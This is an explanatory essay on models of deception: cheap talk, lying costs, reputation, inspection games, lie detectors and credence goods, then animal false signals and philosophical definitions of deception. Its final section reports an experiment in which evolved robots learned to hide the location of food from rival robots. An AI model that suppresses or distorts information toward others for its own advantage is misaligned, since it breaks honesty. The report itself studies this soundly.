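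The rational defender loses in this case, but in Crawford's account his beliefs about attackers in general are correct, and he was unlucky to meet an unusual one. Simple receivers are fooled because they have mistaken beliefs, which rational senders exploit. If fully rational players are common enough, the messages stop mattering and both sides do as well as they would have without communicating.

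*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer that bears on whether receivers discount senders' messages enough. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a number, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 5. The sender's ideal action was above the receiver's by 0, 1 or 2. When it was 2 above, the receiver should in theory have ignored every message and chosen 3. In fact, senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers believed them more than they should have. Messages conveyed less information as the gap between the ideal actions grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. Most choices fitted people who reason one, two or three steps from the literal message. However, the theory assumes that both sides reason correctly about each other, which people may need practice to do, so the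 experiment is weaker evidence about receivers who have dealt with the same kind of sender many times.

In David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel's theory, as Kartik and colleagues summarise it, some players understand other people's strategies only coarsely. For example, a client might know that financial advisers tell the truth nine times in ten, but not that most of their lies come when they have the most to gain. He estimates their overall honesty correctly but trusts them too much in those cases.

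### When lying is costly in itself

A lying cost can make exaggeration common without leaving receivers wrong on average. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) assumes that each further step away from the truth costs the sender more than the last. The cost might represent the work of falsifying accounts, the expected penalty from an audit, or a dislike of lying, which later experiments measure.

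Suppose that the lying cost is k(m − θ)² and the sender's other losses are as before. If senders habitually exaggerate by an amount e, the receiver subtracts e. A sender who adds a little more to her message raises his estimate by the same amount. This is worth 2b to her per unit, because the action moves towards her ideal, but it costs her an extra 2ke per unit in lying costs. She has no reason to change her message when the two are equal:

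e = b/k.

In the solution that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani calculate, a sender in the lowest state tells the truth, and exaggeration rises towards b/k in higher states. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, that limit is 0.2. A sender who exaggerates by this much incurs a lying cost of 0.02 and gains nothing, because the receiver subtracts the right amount and chooses correctly. Telling the truth wouldn't help her, because the receiver would still subtract the usual amount and underestimate the state. An honest referee has the same problem in a profession where everyone else inflates letters of recommendation.

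In Kartik's version the state has an upper limit, so senders near the top run out of room to exaggerate. The highest types therefore group together on the highest messages, and the receiver can tell only that they are somewhere in the group. Below that group, almost every sender claims to be better than she is, but the receiver can work out the exact truth. When lying costs are very large, nearly everyone is close to honest. As these costs approach zero, claims become extremely inflated and large numbers of senders group together, so the receiver learns much less.

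This describes sales talk or company forecasts better than pure cheap talk does, because it explains why people exaggerate in a predictable direction. Pure cheap talk gives no reason for "excellent" to come to mean "average" rather than the reverse. The analyst with credulous investors also exaggerates, but some of her listeners are systematically wrong. Telling the two cases apart would require looking at what receivers do after hearing the claim.

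### Repeated dealing

A sender who will need the receiver's trust again has a further reason to be honest. Suppose that being trusted is worth v to her in each period, and that a lie now would bring an extra one-off gain g. With probability q the receiver discovers the lie afterwards and never trusts her again. She values a payoff one period ahead at d times its present worth, where d is between 0 and 1. Losing trust then costs her

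dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d).

She loses this only if the receiver discovers the lie, so a lie pays when

g > q·d·v/(1 − d).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that g = 10, v = 2 and d = 0.9. The future value of trust is 18, so the sender gains by lying unless the probability of detection, q, is above 10/18, or about 0.56. This threshold has the same form as B/P for a liar who faces a fine, but here the penalty is the loss of future business. The threshold is therefore very sensitive to how much the sender cares about the future. If d is 0.95, trust is worth 38 and a detection probability of about 0.26 is enough to deter her. If d is 0.8, trust is worth 8, and she gains by lying even if discovery is certain.

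The same condition determines whether lying in every period until discovery is more profitable than honesty. In the illustration, with q at 0.3, an honest sender can expect 20 in total. A sender who lies at every opportunity gets 12 in each period for as long as she is trusted, which is worth about 32. Lying is more profitable even though she expects the receiver to discover her eventually. Catching every liar in the end would therefore not show that lying had been a mistake.

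False accusations weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose that in each period there is a probability f that the receiver wrongly concludes an honest sender has lied. The future value of trust falls because the sender may lose it even if she is honest. Lying also raises her chance of losing it only from f to q. If f is 0.1, the future value of trust in the example drops from 18 to about 9.5. Even if every lie is discovered, honesty then saves her only about 8.5, which is less than the gain of 10 from lying. A receiver who wants honest advice therefore has to catch liars and also avoid breaking with honest advisers.

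The calculation also assumes that the sender cannot easily replace the people who stop trusting her. If she can move to customers who haven't heard about the lie, or start again under another name, she loses less than v in each period. And if both sides know which deal will be the last, she has no future trust to protect in that deal.

### The false friend

In the reputation inequality, the receiver stops trusting the sender to punish lying. Lies can also damage trust by revealing what kind of person the sender is. In his lecture notes on reputation, Cabral (2005) distinguishes the first mechanism, trust in repeated games, from the second, reputation as a belief about someone's type.

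Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a receiver who does not know whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposing ones. The receiver can learn which only from the sender's conduct. Friends always tell the truth. An enemy also tells the truth to keep the receiver's trust, until the gain from a lie is large enough to justify losing her reputation. Sobel calls telling this lie "cashing in."

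The reputation inequality shows roughly when the enemy will lie. Suppose the receiver always learns the truth after he has acted, so that q is 1, and keep v = 2 and d = 0.9. Trust is then worth at least 18 to the enemy, and more if she expects a chance to exploit it later. She therefore tells the truth in every deal where a lie would bring her less than 18. Until she first lies, her record is perfect, and the receiver benefits from the accurate information she gives him while the stakes are small.

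A record of honesty in small matters can be poor evidence of honesty in large ones. Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. If enemies never lie when the stakes are small, a hundred truthful reports about small matters do not change this estimate, because a friend and an enemy would both have made them. The receiver learns something only if enemies sometimes lie about small matters. If an enemy would lie in one small deal out of five, ten truthful reports raise the probability that the sender is a friend from 50% to about 90%.

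At that point a rational receiver should rely heavily on the sender, though about one time in ten she will be an enemy. His beliefs are right on average over all senders with such a record, as they were in Crawford and Sobel's model, but that does not help him when he acts on an enemy's lie about something important. Crawford and Sobel's receiver knew the sender's bias and could discount everything she told him. The receiver here cannot discount an enemy's reports without discounting a friend's by the same amount.

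According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the enemy in models of this kind usually builds trust for a time and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. This pattern depends on the receiver finding out about the lie. If he can't tell a lie from an honest mistake or bad luck even after the event, the enemy may keep her reputation and can then exploit his trust again.

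## Models of lying when claims can be checked

Economists have several models of what happens when the receiver of a claim can check it. In these models, whether checking ends lying depends on what a check costs, how often it misses a lie, and whether either side can commit to a policy in advance.

### Free and certain checks

Suppose a seller knows the quality of her good, which is a number from 0 to 100. The buyer considers every value equally likely. She can show him a certificate that he can verify at no cost, or she can say nothing. He would recognise a forged certificate, so she can mislead him only by saying nothing.

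Keeping quiet doesn't work either. If all sellers kept quiet, the buyer would expect a quality of 50, and sellers with anything better would show their certificates. Those still silent would then have qualities below 50, or 25 on average, so sellers between 25 and 50 would show theirs too. The process continues until only a seller with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unraveling. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, credits the result to Viscusi, to Grossman and Hart, and to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

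The same reasoning defeats some misleading truths. A used-car seller who truthfully says that a car will last "between one and three years" deceives a buyer who takes this at face value. But if the buyer knows that she could have proved the exact figure, he will assume that the car will last only one year, because she would have said so if it would last longer.

The argument assumes that the buyer knows the seller has a certificate, that showing it costs her nothing, and that he knows whether she wants him to think the quality is higher or lower. If any of these assumptions fails, some bad news stays hidden. For example, if certificates cost 10, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent. A seller with quality 20 would have 10 left after paying for the certificate, the same as the average quality the buyer expects from silent sellers.

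Now suppose that certificates are free but half the sellers never received one. A seller who shows no certificate may then not have one, so every seller whose certificate shows less than about 41 hides it. If one of these sellers also says she never received a certificate, the buyer can't check that lie, even though he could check any certificate she showed him.

In Escudé's model, the sender gathers her evidence in private. In his main example, the state has a 25% chance of being favourable, and the strongest thing the sender can prove is that this probability has risen to at least 50%. A receiver who sees the proof should treat the probability as exactly 50%. If he assumed anything higher, the sender could secretly switch to a weaker test that meets the 50% standard more often. The sender can therefore benefit from stricter proof. When she can also prove a probability of at least 90%, her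 expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.83.

### Checks that cost money

When checking claims costs money, some lying remains. The *inspection game* is the standard model of this situation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the model to work on arms control in the 1960s. Economists have since applied it to auditing, insurance and pollution.

A supplier tells a customer that each batch of parts has passed a safety test. If the supplier skips the test, she gains g when the customer doesn't check and loses F when he does. A check costs him c, and catching a lie saves him a larger amount, L, the damage that untested parts would have done.

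If the customer always checked, the supplier would always do the test, and he would be wasting his money. If he never checked, she would never do the test, and he would have good reason to start checking. In equilibrium, therefore, each side has to be unpredictable. If he checks with probability q, the supplier expects to gain

(1 − q)g − qF

from a lie. This is zero when

q = g/(g + F).

If he checked less often than this she would always lie, and if he checked more often she never would. For the customer, if a share x of claims are false, a check saves him xL on average and costs c. He is indifferent when

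x = c/L.

Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, g = 5, F = 15, c = 2 and L = 40. The customer then checks a quarter of the claims, and 5% of claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are lies, and he misses 37 or 38 of them. He knows roughly how many lies he misses and could check any of them, but checking more claims would cost him as much as it saved, so this level of undetected lying can continue indefinitely.

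Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Claims checked | Claims that are false | False claims that go undetected, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 3.75% |
| Penalty F rises from 15 to 45 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Gain g rises from 5 to 10 | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| Cost of a check c falls from 2 to 1 | 25% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Tripling the penalty doesn't reduce lying, and more of the lies go undetected. The supplier is more cautious at first, but this gives the customer less reason to check, so he checks less often until lying is worth the risk again. Cheaper checks do reduce lying, because the customer will keep checking even when lies are rarer.

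This result about penalties holds only if the customer adjusts how often he checks. If a regulation fixed the checking rate at 20%, the supplier would gain 1 on average from a lie with a penalty of 15 but lose 1 with a penalty of 25, so the larger penalty would stop her lying. The inspection game is a better model of an employer who sets penalties and decides each day whether to check than of a government that sets both the penalty and the checking rate by law.

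Another assumption in the model is that every supplier will lie when lying is profitable. Suppose instead that only 3% of suppliers would ever lie. Checking a claim would then save the customer at most 1.2 on average, which is less than the 2 it costs, so he would never check. The dishonest 3% could lie every time and never be caught. Like the cheats in Robert Frank's account, they are safe because everyone else is honest.

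### Committing to check

The customer does better if he can commit in advance. Suppose he credibly announces that he will check a random 26% of claims. The supplier would then lose 0.2 on average by lying, so she does all the tests. The checks cost him 0.52 per claim, compared with the 2 per claim he loses without commitment, either on checks or on damage from bad parts. With commitment, larger penalties also help him. If F is 45, he can prevent lying by checking just over 10% of claims.

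Avenhaus and colleagues call an inspector who commits to a strategy in this way a leader. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) studies inspections that take place one after another. The leader can commit to the same random schedule he would have used anyway, and the other party then obeys the rules instead of sometimes breaking them. This lasts only while inspections remain, because someone who knows that the inspector has used his last visit has nothing more to fear from him. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for inspections that sometimes raise false alarms. Under assumptions that Avenhaus and Okada consider reasonable, announcing the procedure leads to compliance.

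The customer may find it hard to keep such a promise. Once he believes that every claim is true, he can save 0.52 per claim by secretly dropping the checks, and if the supplier suspects this, she will start lying again. One remedy is to have the checks done by an auditor on a fixed contract, who saves nothing by skipping one.

Commitment also lets a receiver choose which claims to check. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, a borrower knows how much her project earned and the lender doesn't. If she owes 100 and pays it, the lender doesn't investigate. If she says she can't pay, he investigates and takes whatever he finds. A borrower who earned 150 would keep 50 by paying and nothing by claiming she couldn't, so she has no reason to lie. Here too the lender has to commit to investigating, because in equilibrium every borrower who says she can't pay is telling the truth,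 and he would rather avoid the cost of confirming it.

### Detectors that miss some lies

The next three models have no fines. In the first two, a detector exposes a false claim with probability q, and the sender suffers only from what the receiver does after learning that she lied.

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds such a detector to Crawford and Sobel's model of a sender with a known bias b. In one example, a lawyer must decide how much to rely on an eyewitness who may think she remembers the crime better than she does.

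With b = 0.1 and no detector, the sender can credibly say only whether the state is above or below 0.3. With a detector that catches just one lie in ten, she can be completely honest in equilibrium. The receiver believes any claim that the detector doesn't flag. He responds to a flagged claim with an extreme action, choosing 0 if the claim was 0.5 or more and 1 if it was lower. Likewise, the lawyer would drop a witness caught exaggerating what she knows and rely heavily on one caught falsely claiming to know little.

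Suppose the state is 0.5, so the sender wants 0.6. If she tells the truth she gets 0.5, and her loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If she says 0.6, she gets exactly what she wants nine times in ten, but one time in ten she gets 0. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6², or 0.036, so the truth is better. The most tempting lie for any sender is a claim of 0.5, which costs at least q(1 − q)/4. With these reactions, honesty is therefore an equilibrium whenever

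q(1 − q)/4 ≥ b².

With b = 0.1, a q of about 0.04 is enough.

Better detection can also prevent complete honesty. With b = 0.1 and claims restricted to exact numbers, complete honesty is possible up to a q of about 0.98 and again at exactly 1, but not in between, because a sender may want the receiver to catch her. If he responds to false modesty by choosing 1, a sender in state 0.89, who wants 0.99, can claim a state just under 0.2 and expect to be caught. Balbuzanov shows that allowing vague claims solves this problem. Senders then say something like "0.3 or more", and the receiver assumes the lowest value, as the sceptical car buyer did.

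This result has several limits. If b is above 1/4, the two sides' interests differ too much for complete honesty to be possible unless detection is certain. Even with a smaller b, honesty is only one possible outcome, because the equilibrium with two vague messages also exists for any q below 1. The receiver's beliefs are also hard to accept. After catching a false claim of 0.6, he concludes that the state is 0, though with a sender bias of 0.1 the state is more plausibly 0.5. If he guessed 0.5 instead, a sender in that state would lose nothing by being caught in a lie, and complete honesty would no longer be an equilibrium.

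Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas (2018) study a sender who wants the receiver to take the highest possible action. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe the resulting equilibrium, in which senders above a cutoff tell the truth and those below it claim to be near the top. A middling sender could tell the same lie, but if the receiver detected it, he would take her for one of the worst.

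Suppose, for illustration, that all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, that the receiver chooses the average state given what he knows, and that the sender's payoff equals his action. The cutoff is then

2(1 − q)/(4 − 3q).

With q = 0.5, the cutoff below which senders lie is 0.4. The receiver chooses 0.2 when he catches a liar. He chooses 0.6 in response to any unflagged claim above 0.6, because he knows that some of these claims are lies. A liar therefore expects 0.4, which is what a sender at the cutoff would get for telling the truth. The share of senders who lie falls from 50% with no detection to 40% at q = 0.5 and 25% at q = 0.8. Better detection therefore reduces lying in this model, even though the sender and the receiver have no interests in common.

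### Paying to find out whether a claim is false

In Sadakane and Tam's own model, the receiver hears a claim and then decides whether to pay to check it. Suppose an employer is interviewing job applicants. In the equilibrium that is best for the employer, the strongest applicants describe their records precisely and truthfully, and the weakest falsely make the same claims. Those in the middle say something vague but true, such as "my results were decent". The employer checks some of the impressive claims at random and never checks the vague ones.

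Some applicants have to lie for this to work. If nobody lied, the checker would stop checking, and then everybody would exaggerate, as in the inspection game. Sadakane and Tam find that the information he gets directly from the checks is worth only what they cost. He gains overall because the threat of a check keeps middling applicants honest.

This equilibrium exists only if checks are cheap enough and the employer doesn't already think too highly of the applicants. If he expects most of them to be good, a lie makes an applicant look better than average only when few applicants lie, but when few lie, checking isn't worth the cost.

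Sadakane and Tam also compare a check that shows only whether the claim is true with one that reveals the applicant's full record. If the two cost the same, the employer does better with the less informative check. If he saw the full record, he would treat a middling applicant who had exaggerated as middling. She would have nothing to lose by trying, so everyone would exaggerate and he would learn nothing from their claims. If the check shows only that her claim is false, he will group her with the weakest applicants, which deters her from exaggerating. This result depends on the employer having no other way to punish a liar. An employer who rejected anyone caught exaggerating could deter her with either kind of check.

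### Detection that leads to more lying

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion about how much people lie. Their sender commits to a policy on how often to lie before she learns the state, and the receiver knows the policy. In their example, politicians always want war, but voters will support one only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good for them. Suppose one possible war in three would be good.

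The politicians always say "war is good" when it is true. Let x be the share of bad wars for which they say it too, and let q again be the chance that a lie is detected. Voters who hear "war is good" and see no flag then believe it with probability

(1/3) / [1/3 + (2/3)x(1 − q)].

This is at least 1/2 as long as x(1 − q) is no more than 1/2. The politicians lie as much as they can without losing the voters, so

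x = 1 / [2(1 − q)].

With no detection, the politicians lie about half of the bad wars. When q, the chance that a lie is caught, is 0.25, they lie about two thirds, and when it is 0.5 they lie about all of them. Better detectors in this range catch more lies, but the politicians also tell more, so exactly half of the bad wars still come with a lie that nobody catches. Throughout this range, two thirds of the possible wars go ahead. The voters are right two thirds of the time, which is no better than if they had ignored the politicians and rejected every war.

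Once q passes 0.5, the politicians can't compensate by lying more about bad wars, and further improvements in detection benefit the voters. At q = 0.75 the voters make the right decision 80% of the time. The politicians' best policy now includes saying "war is bad" about roughly half of the *good* wars. If the detector flags this lie, voters learn that the war is good, and if it doesn't, they are still barely willing to support it.

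Detection reduces lying in one model and increases it in another partly because the models differ in how much a liar loses if exposed. Min and Ederer's politicians have nothing to lose by lying about a bad war, because voters would reject the war anyway if they heard the truth. In Dziuda and Salas's model, a middling sender who lies risks the moderately good result that honesty would bring, and Balbuzanov's sender, if exposed, could end up with an action far from the one she wants. Min and Ederer also assume that the sender doesn't mind exposure for its own sake, and they note that dropping this assumption would largely work against their result.

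The other reason is that the model assumes politicians can commit in advance to a policy on when to lie. A politician who has just learned that a war is bad would like to say that it is good every time. Without detection, voters would stop listening if all politicians did this, so the politicians benefit from a policy that limits their lying. When a detector removes some of the lies, voters are more willing to believe what they hear under the same policy, so the politicians lie more. The assumption of commitment suits an organisation whose reporting rules are public and hard to change better than it suits a person deciding what to say on the day.

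Min and Ederer also consider a policy that binds the politicians only some of the time. If it binds one time in three, the share of correct decisions rises from 67% to 75% as q approaches 0.25. Below that point the policy is too weak to make any unflagged statement persuasive, so politicians who want a good war call it bad and hope the detector exposes the lie. At 0.25 their ordinary claims become believable again, and the share of correct decisions falls back to 67% and does not rise until q passes 0.5. A small improvement in detection can therefore make the receiver worse off.

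Detection has no effect, however accurate it is, if the politicians may also say "this war could be good or bad". They say this about every good war and half of the bad ones, and admit that the rest are bad. Voters who know this policy take the vague statement to mean even odds, and support the war. The politicians have said nothing false, so a fact-checker has nothing to flag. In Balbuzanov's model, vague claims helped the receiver because he could assume the worst. Here, the politicians make vague claims about enough good wars to persuade the voters.

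### False alarms

Real detectors also flag true statements. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, as in the supplier example, and that a detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 10% of true claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 45 lies and 95 true claims, so about two thirds of the flagged claims are true. Punishing everyone whose claim is flagged would weaken the incentive to be honest, as false accusations do in repeated dealings.

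Min and Ederer find that a weak lie detector with few false alarms does not benefit voters. It leaves politicians slightly worse off than having no detector, because voters reject some good wars when it flags a true claim as a lie.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study how to balance a detector's two kinds of error, missed lies and false alarms. They apply their model to network security, where a defender may disguise a decoy as a real computer and an attacker looks for signs that it is fake. The sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, so complete honesty is never an equilibrium. Pawlick et al. prove that detectors that focus on catching lies lead to more honesty than detectors that focus on avoiding false alarms, but in their numerical results the receiver does best with a detector that makes both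 errors equally often. They also find that a more accurate detector sometimes benefits the deceiver.

### Claims that buyers can never check

Buyers cannot check some claims even after acting on them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in 1973 that a patient whose appendix is removed will feel the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Economists call such goods and services *credence goods*. If the patient is the only person who might find out, q is zero, and the surgeon can lie without risking a penalty or the loss of the patient's future business.

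In practice, someone else can often check a diagnosis. A pathologist can examine a removed appendix, and a second mechanic can look at a car before the first one replaces a part. But a second opinion costs money, so the inspection game applies again. If a second opinion costs $100 and would save $500 when the repair is unnecessary, it is worth paying for only if more than one diagnosis in five is false. If a mechanic lies less often than that, customers who know the odds have little reason to check, so the mechanic runs little risk of being caught by them.

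Even where nobody can check a seller's claim, a lie works only on buyers who are credulous or have some reason to believe it. If every farmer says her eggs are free-range, buyers who understand the farmers' motives won't pay extra because of the claim.

Undetected lies can therefore last even when listeners can check claims, as long as listeners have some reason to believe the claims and more checking wouldn't be worth the effort. Being able to check is enough to end lying if checking takes no effort and always catches lies, or if listeners can commit to checking so often that lying no longer benefits the liar.

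## Deceptive signals in animals and evolved robots

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The female presumably has no beliefs about what the male believes, so she cannot deceive him under the traditional definition. Biologists still call this deception, so they need a definition that leaves out intention.

### Deception without intention

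The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential definition of deception in *Signals* (2010). Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise it in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. The receiver need not have these probabilities in mind, since Skyrms wants the definition to cover even bacteria.

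Deception here is defined by the sender's benefit rather than its intention. Many signals mislead by accident, but if misleading the receiver benefits the sender, natural selection will keep the signal in use.

Fallis and Lewis accept this general idea but think Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's test you have been misled, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis say a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They also drop the requirement that the signal leave the receiver worse off, because people tell white lies for the hearer's benefit.

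### Can a lie deceive receivers who expect it?

Zack M. Davis assigns probabilities to the firefly case in a forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*. A male approaches a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate is certainly there. The first predator to copy the flash deceives the male, who responds as if the chance of a predator had fallen from 1/6 to zero.

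After many generations, the males' responses may come to fit the new odds. If every predator now flashes, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. The male may still approach, because a mate is worth the risk, and he may be eaten even though the signal has moved his probabilities towards the truth.

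Fallis and Lewis accept the conclusion that the flash was deceptive when the mimicry began but no longer is, because it now only rules out an empty patch and doesn't change the ratio of mates to predators. They call the predator sneaky rather than deceptive.

However, a receiver can know exactly how often senders lie and still be misled. A reader of Davis's post imagines a population in which 49% are good and always tell the truth, 49% are evil and admit it, and 2% are evil and lie about it. If you ask a stranger whether he is good and he says yes, the probability that he is good rises from 49% to about 96%. If he is in fact an evil liar, you are now much further from the truth about whether he is good or evil, which is what you wanted to know. You are nearer the truth only in that the probability of "evil liar" has also risen, from 2% to about 4%. The male firefly likewise needs to know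 whether there is a mate. When a predator flashes, the probability that there is no mate falls from 2/3 to 1/3, even though no mate is there.

Skyrms later offered a different solution with Jeffrey Barrett. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) separate what a signal means from the information it carries, and take its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. A *Photinus* male and female both gain when he finds her, so the flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female". It is false when a predator sends it, however often that happens. The word "wolf" similarly gets its meaning from people who want to warn each other, and would keep it if false alarms became common. David Lewis's convention of truthfulness relied on a similar common interest. Fallis and Lewis (2021) also changed their answer, in *Animal deception and the content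 of signals*, giving a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

### Is the sender exploiting the receiver?

In Skyrms's own example of deception, the sender and receiver share some interests. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, all equally likely. The female signals her type and the male chooses where to mate. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his.

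| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal. The male can't tell them apart, so he chooses the beach as a compromise. Skyrms calls the signal deceptive, but for Fallis and Lewis it works like the empty cup, since the male correctly learns from it that the female is not aquatic.

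In their own example of deception in the same game, terrestrial and amphibious females each claim to be the other type 2/9 of the time at equilibrium. When an amphibious female claims to be terrestrial, the probability the male assigns to her being amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The claim misleads him even though he knows how often females make false claims. But she gains nothing over the vague signal, because he chooses the beach in either case.

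In *Deception as cooperation* (2019), Martínez objects to describing such cases as exploitation. He treats sender and receiver as jointly building a code that connects states of the world to actions. The vague equilibrium gives females an average payoff of 10 and males about 8.7. In another equilibrium, males never choose the beach, which gives females about 4.7 and males 10. Martínez argues that if the female manipulates the male in the first equilibrium, then the male manipulates her in the second by withholding an action she wants.

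A compromise halfway between the two gives females about 7.3 and males about 9.3. In Martínez's version, one signal leads the male to the beach, and terrestrial females send it 70% of the time and amphibious females 30% of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 0.3, so the signal is misleading even by Fallis and Lewis's test. A fair arrangement can therefore include deceptive signals, but it doesn't need them. If both types sent the beach signal half the time, the average payoffs would be the same and the signal would never mislead the male by that test. Neither version is an equilibrium, so self-interested animals would not keep to either.

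In *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021), Davis accepts that nothing in this model makes an individual signal objectively wrong. He imagines a health agency that advises the public against buying masks so that doctors can have them. If the only aim is to get masks to the right people, the advice may be a good signal. But Davis distinguishes signals shaped to reflect the world from signals shaped to control what others do. The distinction is useful for fireflies, where selection has favoured the predator's flash only because it brings males within reach. It is harder to apply to the vague mating signal, which both informs the male and steers him.

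### Why false signals usually stay rare

False signals work less well as they become more common. Suppose that ignoring a true alarm harms a bird, on average, as much as losing 10 units of food, counting the risk of death. If the bird flees, it abandons its food, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 units. When a share x of alarms is false, the average loss from ignoring an alarm is equivalent to 10(1 − x) units, so the bird flees when its food is worth less than that. It therefore flees from a share 1 − x of alarms.

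A thief that calls falsely gets food worth 4 if the bird flees, and spends 3 on following and calling. Its average profit is

4(1 − x) − 3.

When false alarms are very rare, the profit from giving one is almost 1, so some animals will start to give them. The profit falls to 0.6 when 10% of alarms are false, and to zero at 25%. Above 25%, thieves would do better to look for their own food. Some dishonesty therefore persists, as in the inspection game.

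The limit can be high. If calling lowered a bird's payoff by 1 instead of 3, birds would benefit from false alarms until these made up 75% of the total. And if ignoring a true alarm lowered a bird's payoff by 100, every bird would go on fleeing until 90% of alarms were false. Skyrms and Barrett note that in some species most alarm calls are in fact false. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez, 2015) describes games in which deceptive signals can occur at any frequency without ending communication. In the mating example, amphibious females could claim to be terrestrial every time and the male would still do best to choose the beach.

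### Drongos and other animals

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, can partly escape this limit by varying its lies. Drongos follow other animals, including birds called pied babblers, and give true alarms when they see predators, which lets the babblers spend less time watching for danger. But when a babbler finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take what the babbler drops.

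Flower, Gribble and Ridley studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert for *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (2014). Stolen food made up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight. Each drongo had 9 to 32 alarm calls, many copied from other species.

In one experiment, Flower and colleagues gave food to 20 babblers, played them recorded calls and timed how long they took to resume feeding. The babblers took longer after a drongo's imitation of a babbler or starling alarm than after a drongo's own alarm. In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarms at intervals of 20 minutes. Their response weakened when all three alarms were the same type, but not when the third was a different type.

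Wild drongos seem to take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, they changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and more often after a failure than after a success. After a failure, drongos that changed their call were more likely to get the food. The playback results are strong, but these two differences are only just statistically significant (P = 0.039 and 0.045). Flower and colleagues warn that victims may eventually stop responding to a drongo's whole repertoire, or learn to recognise the individual caller.

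Capuchin monkeys also use false alarms to get food. Skyrms and Barrett describe experiments by Brandon Wheeler, who put pieces of banana on feeding platforms. Nearly all the deceivers were low-ranking monkeys trying to steal from higher-ranking ones. About 40% of their false alarms made nearby dominant monkeys flee, and about 70% of those got the caller more food, so about 28% of all false alarms succeeded in getting food. The victims tolerate many false alarms because stopping to check a real one is dangerous.

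Mantis shrimps bluff about their ability to fight. They defend the cavities they live in with powerful strikes, but a newly moulted shrimp has a soft body and can't fight. Steger and Caldwell reported in *Intraspecific Deception by Bluffing* (1983) that newly moulted shrimps still threaten intruders, and often drive them away. An intruder could expose the bluff by attacking, but most shrimps that threaten are able to fight. The bluff stays fairly rare because a shrimp is soft for only a short time after each moult.

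Paper wasps test each other's signals of dominance by fighting. The black markings on a female's face indicate how dominant she is, and they seem to take few resources to grow, so weak wasps might be expected to grow the markings of strong ones. In *A Socially Enforced Signal of Quality in a Paper Wasp* (2004), Tibbetts and Dale altered the markings of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered markings than toward losers in the control group. A fight shows whether a wasp is as strong as her markings indicate, because she can't fake strength, and the extra aggression acts as a penalty. Since the experimenters altered the markings themselves, the result shows what a dishonest wasp would suffer but doesn't measure how common such wasps are.

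### Robots that came to hide food

In animals, it is hard to separate the effect of competition from everything else in a species' history. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, avoided this problem by evolving robots in the laboratory. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) describes an arena with a food source at one end and a "poisoned" area at the other. Ten robots earned points for time spent near the food. Each could emit a blue light that the others saw through their cameras. A program called a controller turned what each robot sensed into movement and light. The experimenters selected controllers according to the robots' scores, and random mutations supplied new variants.

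The robots soon learned to find the food but at first flashed at random. Because they gathered at the food, most of the light came from there and revealed its location. This harmed the robots already feeding, since there was room for only eight, according to National Geographic's version of the article. By the 50th generation, robots were much less likely to flash near the food than elsewhere, and other robots were less attracted to the light. These changes arose from competition for food, mutation and selection, without anyone programming the robots to hide anything.

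Fallis and Lewis hold that a robot that only turns off its light near food is withholding information, which is not always deception. A robot that flashes mostly away from food could mislead any robot that still treats light as a sign of food, but only until the others adapt.

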